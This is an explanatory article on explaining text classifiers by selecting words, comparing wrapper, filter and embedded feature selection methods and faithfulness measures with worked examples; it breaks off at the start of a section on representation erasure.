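# Wrapper, filter and embedded methods for selecting the words that explain a text classifier's decisions

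## What does it mean to explain a text classifier by selecting words?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a document one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort news stories by topic or mark film reviews as positive or negative. A common way to explain one of these decisions is to point to the few words in the document that produced it. Choosing those words is a version of feature selection, an older problem in statistics in which the task is to keep a few useful inputs out of many. Statisticians sort feature selection methods into three families: wrappers, filters and embedded methods. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, argued that the same families cover the methods for explaining single predictions.

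### The classifier and its features

A feature is one input that the classifier can use. For text, it is nearly always a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The simplest classifiers treat a document as a bag of words, which ignores word order and has one number for each word in the vocabulary, either a count or a 1 for present and 0 for absent. Vocabularies often had hundreds of thousands of words when Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) surveyed the field in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, though initially removing the rarest and most common words could reduce the number to 15,000.

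Neural classifiers take the tokens in order. In a typical design, a pretrained network such as BERT turns the whole document into a list of numbers, and a final layer, the classification head, turns that list into a probability for each label. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. Let s(x) be the probability it gives to the label it predicted for the full document x. That label stays fixed when words are deleted. For example, if the classifier labels a review "positive" with probability 0.78 and half of the review is then deleted, the score of the shortened review is still the probability of "positive", even if that has fallen below one half.

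Small models of this kind are still in use alongside large language models. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned encoders of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The encoders matched the prompted models and often beat them, at one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and latency. Newer language models may have changed the accuracy result. For explanation, a more important difference is that a fine-tuned encoder exposes its class probabilities, while a hosted language model often returns only the label or a provider-specific substitute for a probability. Most of the methods in this field need the probability, and many also need access to the network's internals.

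### Rationales

In text classification, "rationale" first meant a person's justification for a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to label film reviews as positive or negative and to highlight the phrases that justified the label. Their guidelines gave "The romance was enchanting" as one example. They wanted better training data, and using the highlighted phrases as an extra training signal raised accuracy on their test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Their annotators agreed well on the labels but less well on how much to highlight. One averaged about five phrases per review and another more than eleven.

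Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, made the rationale an output of the model. They defined it as a subset of the input's words that should form short, coherent pieces of text and suffice on its own for nearly the same prediction as the full document. Their example is a beer review with separate ratings for look and smell. If the model predicts five stars for look, the rationale should be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and should exclude the remarks about caramel aroma.

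An annotator's rationale consists of the words that a person sees as evidence for the label, while a rationale in the second sense is evidence about the model. The two can differ because a model can reach the right label using words that no person would highlight.

Many explanation methods output an attribution vector, a list with one importance score per word, rather than a set of words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) distinguishes the two but notes that people routinely convert a vector into a set by taking the k words with the highest scores. To choose k, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, uses the average length of the human rationales in each dataset.

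Finding the best subset of words by checking every one is practical only for the shortest texts. A document of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so a twenty-word review has more than a million, and the film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens. Every method therefore avoids searching every subset, and the wrapper, filter and embedded families do this in different ways.

### Wrappers, filters and embedded methods

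Guyon and Elisseeff distinguish the families by how feature selection relates to the learning algorithm. A wrapper treats the learning algorithm as a black box. It proposes a subset of features, trains a model on them, and scores the subset by how well that model predicts. A filter selects features before training, "independently of the chosen predictor", typically by computing a score for each feature from the data and keeping the highest-scoring ones. An embedded method selects features during training, so it is usually specific to one kind of model.

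Wrapper, filter and embedded methods have all been described as static selection. They choose one set of features for the whole model and discard the rest for every document. This helps explain how the model behaves in general, but it does little to explain why the model misclassified a particular review.

Dynamic selection chooses features separately for each document. The word "fresh" may decide the label of a restaurant review that praises the fish but have no bearing on one that describes the waiter as fresh out of college. A static method has to keep or drop the word for both reviews. *Learning to Explain* (2018) calls dynamic selection "instancewise feature selection" and contrasts it with ordinary feature selection, which yields global importance for a whole dataset.

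Treviso and Martins get from the static column to the dynamic one by replacing both components of the older scheme. An explainer replaces the feature selector, and the classifier whose decision needs explaining replaces the learning algorithm. A wrapper then becomes an explainer that runs the classifier on altered copies of the document and records its outputs. A filter becomes an explainer that scores each word, usually from the classifier's internal quantities, and keeps the highest-scoring words. In an embedded method, the explainer is part of the classifier, which outputs the selected words together with the prediction.

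The gradient of the output with respect to a word measures how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent the word change slightly. Attention is a mechanism in many neural networks that gives each word a weight and combines the words in proportion to those weights.

| Family | Static selection: one set of words for the whole model | Dynamic selection: a new set of words for each document |
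|---|---|---|
| Wrappers | Add or drop features step by step and retest the model each time (forward selection, backward elimination) | Run the classifier on altered copies of the document: strip words away one after another (input reduction), erase a word or its internal representation (leave-one-out and related erasure methods), or fit a simple local model to many altered copies (LIME) |
| Filters | Score each word by its statistical association with a label (pointwise mutual information), or repeatedly discard the features with the smallest weights (recursive feature elimination) | Rank words by gradient, by a relevance score passed back through the network layer by layer (layerwise relevance propagation), or by ordinary attention weight, and keep the top k |
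| Embedded | Add a penalty during training that pushes many weights to exactly zero (ℓ1-regularisation), alone or mixed with a second penalty (elastic net) | Let the classifier draw at random which words to pass on (stochastic attention), or use attention that can give a word a weight of exactly zero (sparse attention) |

Attention appears in two rows because standard and sparse attention discard words at different stages. Standard attention computes its weights with softmax, a function that gives every word at least a little weight. To get a short explanation, someone has to cut off the ranking afterwards, and the words below the cut still took part in the prediction. Treviso and Martins therefore count top-k softmax attention as a filter. Sparse attention is an embedded method because it sets some weights to exactly zero, so the classifier selects words as it computes its prediction. Treviso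 and Martins compare this to ℓ1-regularisation, which also produces zeros without anyone having to pick a threshold.

The analogy is looser in some rows than in others. A static wrapper trains a new model for every subset it tries, while a dynamic wrapper scores each subset by querying one trained classifier. Treviso and Martins call this resemblance only "somewhat reminiscent". The analogy is weaker still for filters, because the 2003 definition makes a filter independent of the predictor, whereas gradients and attention weights are computed from the predictor. Static and dynamic filters share only the procedure of scoring first and cutting afterwards. The categories also overlap within the static column, where the table lists recursive feature elimination as a filter but Guyon and Elisseeff discuss it among the embedded methods.

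Other writers group the methods differently. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025) classes gradient-based explainers as wrappers, along with LIME and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify methods by five mathematical choices instead of by family, including what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input the method compares the document with. Their scheme is finer, and probably better for predicting when two methods will disagree. The three families have the advantage of corresponding to practical questions: how much access to the model a method needs, how many times it must run the model, and whether it works on a classifier someone else has already trained.

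### Faithful and plausible explanations

Different methods often select different words for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. We therefore need a standard for choosing between selections, and the literature has two that are easy to confuse.

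An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stressed this distinction because many earlier papers had blurred it. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since it gives the judge confidence in reasons the model never used.

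They therefore argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting explanations. Anyone who could tell whether the highlighted words were the ones the model relied on would already understand the model and not need the highlighting. Measuring whether explanations improve people's work does not help either. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier works.

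Treviso and Martins hold that embedding the explainer in the classifier "naturally favors faithfulness", because the mechanism that explains the decision can also influence it. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a method said to be inherently interpretable needs the same tests as any other explanation method. Their example is attention, which people took to be interpretable until experiments cast doubt on it. They also expect every method to fail somewhere, since a short explanation of a complicated computation has to leave something out, so they want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as all or nothing.

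In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found no detectable correlation between their faithfulness scores and agreement with human rationales (|r| below 0.04).

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Since nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, researchers test faithfulness by changing the input. The two standard measures come from DeYoung and colleagues. Let R be the selected words. Then

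sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is the fall in the model's confidence when only the selected words remain. Lower is better. A value near zero means that the selected words support the prediction about as well as the full document does, and a negative value means that the model is more confident with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the selected words are removed. Higher is better, and a negative value is a bad sign because the model is more confident without the words that are supposed to explain its prediction. The idea goes back to Zaidan and colleagues, who deleted highlighted phrases from their training documents and required the classifier to be less confident of the label on the remaining text.

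In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a classifier scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with probability 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so the sufficiency of that two-word rationale is the difference, 0.06. One weakness of this measure is that a model trained on ordinary reviews may respond to a fragment like "gorgeous seductive" in ways that tell us little about how it handles real text.

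A comparison between two methods is fair only if both select about the same number of words, because a rationale that includes the whole document has a perfect sufficiency of zero. To avoid depending on one value of k, DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

The two measures can also disagree about which rationale is better. Take a document with s(x) = 0.90 and two rationales of equal length. The first scores 0.88 alone, and the document without it scores 0.85. The second scores 0.60 alone, and the document without it scores 0.40. The first rationale is better on sufficiency (0.02 against 0.30), but the second is better on comprehensiveness (0.50 against 0.05). Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur and attribute them to an ambiguity in the rationale itself. Highlighting a set of words can mean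 "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough for the prediction", and the highlighting alone does not show which is meant. On their account, neither measure is correct in general, and the choice depends on what the explanation is for. A good score on one measure is no evidence about the claim that the other tests.

### Two toy reviews

Scoring words one at a time makes most sense if each word contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, which they report without endorsing. Two invented reviews, each with an invented scoring rule, violate this assumption in opposite ways. In both, the classifier predicts "positive" if the positive score is 0.5 or more.

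Review A is "superb cast great film". Its positive score is min(1, superb + great), where each word counts 1 if present and 0 if absent. "Cast" and "film" have no effect.

Review B is "not bad". The classifier's positive score is 0.5 for the empty text, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.8 for both words together.

| Review | Words present | Positive score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
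| A | "superb" and "great" | 1 | positive |
| A | only one of "superb" and "great" | 1 | positive |
| A | neither "superb" nor "great" | 0 | negative |
| B | "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | positive |
| B | "not" | 0.4 | negative |
| B | "bad" | 0.1 | negative |
| B | none | 0.5 | positive |

The two strong words in Review A are redundant, because either one alone is enough for the full score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this behaviour saturation and illustrate it with a small network in which the joint effect of two inputs stops growing once one of them is fully on.

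The words in Review B interact. Alone, "not" lowers the score from its starting point of 0.5 by 0.1, and "bad" lowers it by 0.4. If these effects added up, the two words together would bring the score to 0, but the actual score is 0.8. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed a more extreme example for static selection, in which two variables carry no information about the class individually but easily separate the classes when used together.

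## How do the three families choose features for a whole model?

To choose one set of features for a whole model, a selection method starts with a table of bags of words, with one row for each training document and one column for each word in the vocabulary. The method deletes some of the columns, and the classifier learns from the rest. A word without a column cannot affect any later decision.

The classifiers in this setting are usually simple. A linear classifier has one weight per word, adds the weights of the words in the document to a constant, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. A decision tree tests one feature after another. Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the individual words under each label, as if words occurred independently once the label is known.

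### Wrappers and the cost of retraining

Kohavi and John (1997) give the standard account of wrappers in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*. To score a subset of features, they remove all the other features from the data, train the classifier on what remains, and estimate its accuracy by five-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. They then subtract 0.1% from the estimated accuracy for each feature in the subset, so that the smaller of two equally accurate subsets scores higher.

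Forward selection starts with no words. It trains a separate classifier on each word in the vocabulary and keeps the word that gives the highest accuracy. It then trains a new classifier for each remaining word, combined with the words already kept, and continues until no addition improves accuracy.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 reviews are positive. "Bad" occurs in 200 reviews, 150 of them negative, so a classifier that predicts "negative" when a review contains "bad" and "positive" otherwise is right 60% of the time. "Worst" occurs in 80 reviews, 72 of them negative, and gives 56.4% alone. "Superb" occurs in 40 reviews, 36 of them positive, and gives 53.2% alone. Forward selection therefore picks "bad" first. If every review that contains "worst" also contains "bad", adding "worst" changes no predictions. But if ten of the positive reviews that contain "bad" also contain "superb", and none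 of the negative ones do, adding "superb" corrects ten mistakes and raises the accuracy to 61%. Apart from noise in cross-validation, forward selection then picks "superb" second, although "worst" did better alone.

Backward elimination instead starts with the whole vocabulary, then repeatedly tries removing each word in turn and drops the one whose removal does the least harm. Words that work only in combination have a better chance of surviving because they are all present at the start. The drawback is that every early step trains classifiers on almost the full vocabulary.

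Both procedures are greedy, meaning that they take the best single step available and never revisit it. Scoring every subset instead is infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of 15,000 words has 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with more than 4,500 digits. Guyon and Elisseeff note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Exact methods for related problems have similar difficulties. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021), Naylor, French and colleagues tried to predict deaths in hospital from admission notes with several methods that search for a small tree or a short list of rules. Three of them did not finish in a reasonable time. A fourth, which looks for a provably optimal decision tree, scored 51.02 with an hour to train, on a scale where guessing scores 50.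 Logistic regression, a linear classifier, scored 81.07 on the same task.

Greedy search is feasible but slow. Choosing 100 words out of 15,000 by forward selection means scoring about 1.5 million subsets. With five-fold cross-validation, that takes about 7.5 million training runs, or almost three months at one second each. Backward elimination from 15,000 words to 100 means scoring about 112 million subsets, most of them with thousands of words. Kohavi and John sped up backward elimination by combining the most promising single removals into one larger step. On a DNA dataset with 180 features, this cut the number of subsets scored from a projected 30,240 to 3,555. The search still took 46 hours on a 1990s workstation, while training the same decision tree once on all the features took about a minute and a half.

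### Why a more thorough search can do worse

A cross-validation score is an estimate, and a search that compares many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose every word subset is useless, with a true accuracy of 50%. Accuracies estimated on 100 documents then have a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the estimates are independent, the best of ten will average about 58% and the best of a thousand about 66%. The longer search produces a higher score even though all the subsets are equally useless. This is a form of overfitting, in which a choice fits chance patterns in the training data and does badly on new data.

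Kohavi and John demonstrated the effect on a dataset with random features and labels. With 100 training examples, the search overestimated the accuracy by 26%. They thought the danger was modest for larger datasets. They cite a count of 70 searches on datasets with more than 250 examples. Ten of these searches overestimated the accuracy by more than two standard deviations, while one would expect three or four to be that far off in either direction. They also point out that a wrapper only has to rank the subsets correctly, so overestimating the accuracy of all of them does little harm.

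Greedy search is somewhat less prone to overfitting because it evaluates fewer subsets. *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods* (Reunanen, 2003) showed that researchers had been comparing search methods by the same cross-validation scores that guided the searches, which favours methods that try more subsets. Some published claims that more exhaustive search performs better were not supported on independent test data.

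Kohavi and John compared greedy forward selection with best-first search, which keeps a record of the subsets it has already scored and can go back to one of them. On eight real datasets, a decision tree averaged 84.53% accuracy with all features, 86.67% with greedy selection and 86.64% with best-first search, so the extra searching did not improve accuracy. On six artificial datasets, the averages were 86.06%, 76.47% and 88.55%, so greedy selection did worse than using all the features.

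One of the artificial datasets shows how this happens. Its label is 1 if features A₀ and A₁ are both 1, or if B₀ and B₁ are both 1. A fifth feature matches the label 75% of the time, and a sixth is random. Greedy selection picks the fifth feature, then stops at 75% accuracy because adding any other single feature doesn't help. Best-first search finds the four features that define the label and reaches 100%. How much this matters for text depends on how often the evidence for a label is spread over words that are individually weak, which the artificial datasets don't measure.

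### Filters: scoring words from counts

A filter selects words without training the classifier. For 15,000 words, it computes 15,000 scores from the labelled documents and sorts them once, whereas a wrapper needs millions of training runs.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

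Here P(w, c) is the share of documents that contain w and have label c, P(w) is the share that contain w, and P(c) is the share with label c. A PMI of zero means that the word and the label are independent. Mutual information averages the same logarithm over all four combinations of word and label:

I(w) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

where x is "w present" or "w absent" and y is "positive" or "negative". It measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears, on average, when we learn whether the document contains the word.

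PMI and mutual information can rank the same words differently. Of the 1,000 reviews above, 500 are positive. "Superb" occurs in 40 reviews, 36 of them positive, and a minor actor's name occurs in two, both positive. The PMI of "superb" with the label "positive" is log₂(0.036 / (0.04 × 0.5)) = log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. For the name, it is log₂(0.002 / (0.002 × 0.5)) = log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The mutual information of "superb" is the sum of four terms, 0.0305 − 0.0093 − 0.0227 + 0.0235, or about 0.022 bits. The same calculation for the name gives about 0.002 bits.

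| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | PMI with "positive" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 36 | 4 | 0.85 bits | 0.022 bits |
| rare name | 2 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.002 bits |

PMI ranks the name first, but mutual information ranks "superb" first, with a score about eleven times the name's. Any word that occurs only in positive reviews has the highest possible PMI with "positive" in this collection, one bit, however rare the word is. If a word unrelated to the label occurs in two reviews, the chance that both are positive is one in four, but if it occurs in 40, the chance that at least 36 are positive is below one in ten million. The name has low mutual information because 998 of the 1,000 reviews do not contain it, and its absence reveals almost nothing about their labels.

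This weakness of PMI is serious in practice because rare words make up a large part of most vocabularies. Forman (2003), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification*, describes a collection of computer science abstracts in which 7,333 of about 12,500 words occurred fewer than three times. A list of the words with the highest PMI would consist largely of these rare words.

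The older literature uses confusing names for these scores. Formulas in the survey *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* show that text researchers used "mutual information" for the pointwise score (PMI) and "information gain" for what other fields call mutual information. So when Yang and Pedersen (1997) reported in *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* that "mutual information" performed poorly, they meant PMI. They blamed its bias towards rare words and its sensitivity to errors in the estimated probabilities.

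Yang and Pedersen compared five scores and found information gain and chi-squared, a statistical test of independence, the most effective. Using information gain on a collection of Reuters news stories, they could remove up to 98% of the distinct words and still improve the average precision of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a document by looking at the most similar training documents. Surprisingly, keeping the words that occur in the most documents did about as well, even though a document count ignores the labels. The count correlated strongly with both scores, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding rare words. Another score, which measures how consistently a word recurs across related documents, kept up with these three only until half the vocabulary was removed. The later survey combined results from several such experiments and ranked PMI last by a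 wide margin.

Forman ran a larger comparison of twelve scores on 229 two-label problems from 19 datasets. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. The problems averaged 31 negative documents for every positive one, so a classifier could be highly accurate by labelling everything negative. Forman therefore relied mainly on the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of documents labelled positive that are positive) with recall (the share of positive documents that the classifier finds).

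A new score, bi-normal separation, performed best overall. It converts the shares of positive and negative documents that contain the word to the corresponding points on a standard normal curve, then measures the distance between the two points. For "superb", the shares are 7.2% and 0.8%, which are 0.95 apart on that scale. Shares of 53.2% and 46.8% also differ by 6.4 percentage points but are only 0.16 apart. The rare name scores 0.64 under Forman's rule of replacing a share of zero with 0.05%, so bi-normal separation also ranks "superb" first.

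Bi-normal separation came within 1% of the best F-measure on 65% of the problems, compared with 40% for information gain. Bi-normal separation was also the only score that clearly improved on using all the words, and it did best with 500 to 1,000 words. Information gain did better when precision was the goal, and when only 20 to 50 words could be selected. The result for 20 to 50 words is more relevant to explanation than the 65% figure, because a list of 500 words is too long for people to read.

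Forman did not test PMI, citing its poor results in the earlier study, but did test the ratio of the two shares, which ranks the words that favour the positive class in the same order as PMI, apart from ties. Forman found this ratio ineffective, partly because it neglects words that count against a label. In a search for Forman's own home page, for example, "boxer" and "champion" are useful because they rule out pages about George Foreman. In a further experiment, giving more weight to words that favour the label improved precision, and giving more to words against it improved recall.

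Filters ignore the classifier, and better scores do not fix this. Kohavi and John give an example with seven features, in which the label is 1 if at least three of them are 1. The features are interchangeable, so any filter that scores them separately must give them all the same score. But naive Bayes, trained on every possible case, is right 83.59% of the time with all seven features and 88.28% with any six. A wrapper can discover that dropping a feature helps because it tests the classifier itself. In Kohavi and John's experiments with naive Bayes, the wrapper significantly outperformed a filter on six of fourteen datasets and never did significantly worse. However, none of those datasets had more than 180 features, and Forman considers wrappers often impractical for large text collections.

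### Words that matter only together

The most basic limitation of scoring words one at a time is that some words are informative only in combination. Guyon and Elisseeff give an extreme example in which two variables separate the classes only when used together. They place four clusters of points at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and label each cluster with the exclusive or (XOR) of its coordinates, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

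In a version with words, two words each occur in half of the documents, independently of each other, and a document is positive if it contains exactly one of them. Half of the documents with the first word are positive, and so are half of those without it. Its PMI and mutual information with the label are therefore both zero, and the same holds for the second word. But together the two words determine the label completely, so their joint mutual information with it is one bit. Any filter based on single-word scores would rank both words at the bottom of the vocabulary, along with the irrelevant words.

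Forward selection fails here as well, because neither word alone raises the accuracy above 50%. Backward elimination can succeed because it starts with both words, and removing either lowers the accuracy. Kohavi and John observed this difference on an artificial dataset with ten features, in which the label is 1 if at least three of seven relevant features are 1. Best-first search starting from no features selected none, which gave an accuracy of 77.34%, the same as always predicting the more common label. Starting from all ten features, it selected the seven relevant ones, and the decision tree reached 100%.

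Even backward elimination helps only if the classifier can use the combination. No linear classifier can compute XOR from the two words, because it gives each word a fixed weight whatever else is in the document. One remedy is to add a column for the pair, which is 1 when both words are present. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding products of features suspected of interacting, as far as computing resources allow. Text quickly reaches that limit, since 15,000 words form more than 112 million pairs.

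They also give a less extreme example, probably closer to ordinary language, in which a feature that is useless alone improves the separation that another feature provides. "Not" may be such a word, because it is about as common in praise as in complaints but changes the meaning of the words that follow it.

Scoring words one at a time also fails to detect redundancy. If "highly" and "recommended" always occur together, both get the same high score and take up two places on the list, although the second adds nothing. But correlated words are not always redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff construct two features that are noisy signs of the same label, with independent noise. Averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2, so keeping both helps. A filter that drops every word correlated with one it has already chosen would lose this benefit.

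### Embedded selection with an ℓ1 penalty

Embedded methods avoid the wrapper's repeated training by making selection part of a single training run. Decision trees do this in a simple way, since they use only the features that they choose to split on. For linear models, the usual method is to add a penalty on the weights to the quantity that training minimises. A direct penalty on the number of non-zero weights would be the most natural choice, but minimising it exactly leads back to a search over subsets. The ℓ1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights instead. With squared error as the measure of fit, statisticians call the result the lasso. It finds the weights w that minimise

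½ ‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where X is the table of documents and words, y holds the labels as numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

We can see why this produces exact zeros by looking at a case where the columns of X are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and no two overlap. Let ŵ be the ordinary least-squares weights, the ones that training would find without a penalty. The squared error is then a constant plus ½ Σ (wⱼ − ŵⱼ)², so the problem splits into a separate one for each word: minimise

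½ (w − ŵ)² + λ |w|

For positive w, the slope of this function is w − ŵ + λ, which is zero at w = ŵ − λ. This solution is valid only if ŵ is greater than λ. For negative w, the slope is w − ŵ − λ, which is zero at w = ŵ + λ, and this solution is valid only if ŵ is less than −λ. If ŵ lies between −λ and λ, neither solution is valid. The minimum is then at exactly w = 0, because moving away from zero in either direction raises the penalty at least as fast as it reduces the error. The penalty therefore moves every weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero.

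With λ = 0.5, three least-squares weights of 2.0, 0.3 and −0.9 become 1.5, 0 and −0.4. The last column of the table shows the weights under a squared penalty, ½ λ w², which divides each least-squares weight by 1 + λ.

| Least-squares weight | With ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.5 | With squared penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The squared penalty shrinks all three weights but removes none of them, because its slope approaches zero as a weight does. The ℓ1 penalty increases at the same rate however small the weight is, so a word keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Sparse attention produces exact zeros in a related way, within a single document.

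Real word columns overlap, so such a simple formula would not give the three weights above, but a word still gets a weight of zero if its overlap with the part of the labels that the other words leave unexplained is no greater than λ. Text classifiers also tend to use a measure of fit designed for labels instead of squared error, and the ℓ1 penalty sets some weights to zero there too. Guyon and Elisseeff describe one application in which an ℓ1 penalty alone drove enough weights to zero in a support vector machine, and note that backward elimination could remove more features.

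They see two practical advantages of embedded methods over wrappers. An embedded method can learn from all the training data, because it does not have to hold some back to score each subset, and it does not retrain from scratch for each subset. In practice, choosing λ still requires some retraining, usually to try several values, but this takes a few dozen runs rather than millions.

### Correlated words and the elastic net

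The lasso's choices become unstable when words are strongly correlated. Suppose "highly" and "recommended" always occur together. Only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. If the best sum is 1.2, weights of 1.2 and 0, 0 and 1.2, or 0.6 and 0.6 all fit the data equally well, and the ℓ1 penalty is the same for all three. The solution returned depends on the details of the algorithm. When the two words are only nearly identical, the lasso typically keeps the one that fits slightly better and drops the other. Changing a few training reviews can then reverse the choice.

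The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the ℓ1 penalty. The squares of weights 1.2 and 0 sum to 1.44, while the squares of weights 0.6 and 0.6 sum to 0.72, so the even split has a smaller penalty. The elastic net therefore tends to keep correlated words together with similar weights. It still sets the weights of weak words to exactly zero, because the squared penalty has almost no slope near zero and the ℓ1 penalty acts there as before.

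The choice between the lasso and the elastic net often makes little difference to prediction, but it matters more to someone reading the list of selected words. If a lasso list includes "recommended" but not "highly", a reader could conclude that only "recommended" is associated with praise, when the model needed just one of the two words. The elastic net gives a fuller list, but there are more words to read and a second penalty strength to choose.

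### Recursive feature elimination

Recursive feature elimination starts by training a linear classifier (originally a support vector machine) on all the words. It removes the word whose weight is closest to zero, retrains on the remaining words, and repeats until the list is short enough.

Retraining is important because a word's weight depends on which other words are present. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for "superb", −0.8 for "dull", and 0.6 each for "highly" and "recommended", which again always occur together. Keeping the two words with the largest absolute weights after one training run would select "superb" and "dull". Recursive elimination first removes "highly" and retrains the model. The weight of "recommended" then rises to about 1.2 because it now stands in for both words. The method removes "dull" next, leaving "superb" and "recommended".

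Recursive elimination has traits of all three families, so authors disagree about where it belongs. It fits Treviso and Martins's account of filters, which may get their scores by "training the model once and thresholding the feature weights", a step that recursive elimination repeats. It can be called an embedded method because the scores come from the model's own training. For a linear support vector machine, as Guyon and Elisseeff note, the word with the smallest absolute weight is also the one whose removal changes the training objective least, so the weights are a sound basis for the ranking. Recursive elimination could also be called a wrapper, since it proceeds like backward elimination and retrains the model at every step.

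Unlike a wrapper, recursive elimination needs access to the model's weights, so it does not work on a black box. It takes much less computation than backward elimination, because each step requires one training run instead of one for every remaining word. Reducing 15,000 words to 100 by removing one word at a time takes 14,900 runs, while removing half of the remaining words each time brings the list down to 117 in seven rounds.

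Other methods also combine the families. Guyon and Elisseeff report work that used a linear model with an ℓ1 penalty to select features and then trained a non-linear model on them. The selection step is an embedded method for the linear model, but it acts as a filter for the non-linear one.

### What a global word list can explain

If a classifier was trained only on the selected words, words not on the list had no influence on any of its decisions. This is a stronger guarantee of faithfulness than most explanation methods offer. It does not apply to a list that was produced by a filter and never used for training, because a ranking by mutual information describes the labelled documents, and a classifier trained on the full vocabulary may rely on quite different words.

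For a linear classifier, a reader can also work out each decision exactly. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for "superb" and −0.4 for "dull", with no constant. A review that contains both words scores 1.1, so the classifier labels it positive. A review that contains only "dull" scores −0.4 and is labeled negative. "Superb" is at the top of the global list, but it helps explain the second decision only in the sense that the review lacks it. So even with a linear classifier, the reader needs the weights and the document as well as the list to explain a decision.

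Naylor and colleagues used this property to check LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that can explain a model without using its weights. They trained a logistic regression on hospital notes and calculated exactly how much each term contributed to the prediction for one patient, which gave them a correct answer to compare the methods with. SHAP's list of the most important terms matched the true list except for one missing term and one extra. LIME's list shared only two terms with the true list, "intubated" and a shortened form of "unresponsive". The comparison covers a single patient, so it is weak evidence about either method.

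A word missing from the list can still be related to the label. Kohavi and John call a feature strongly relevant if removing it alone would make even the best possible classifier worse. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but can still help when certain others are missing. "Highly" and "recommended" in the example above are both weakly relevant at best, since either can replace the other, and a selection method may drop one of them.

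The list also depends on the learning algorithm. In the artificial dataset with the feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time, a decision tree does best without that feature, while naive Bayes improves from 87.50% to 90.62% with it. On the DNA data, greedy selection chose eleven of the 180 features for each algorithm, and nine were the same for both. This overlap is some evidence that the features reflect the data and not just the biases of one algorithm.

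A global list is least informative for neural classifiers, where a word has no fixed weight. Treviso and Martins note that in a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to a feature is that feature's weight, which is the same for every document. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the rest of the text. If a word raises the positive score by 0.4 in half of the reviews that contain it and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, its average effect is zero. A list based on average effects would omit the word, even though it may have determined the label of any of those reviews.

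## What does removing one word at a time show about a prediction?

To find out whether a word mattered in one particular review, we can delete it and run the classifier again. Leave-one-out does this for every word in turn. The score of word i is

LOO(i) = s(x) − s(x without word i)

where s is, as before, the probability of the label that the classifier predicted for the full document. A positive score means that the classifier is less confident without the word, and a negative score means that the word counted against the prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) define a word's importance this way in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*.

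### Representation erasure

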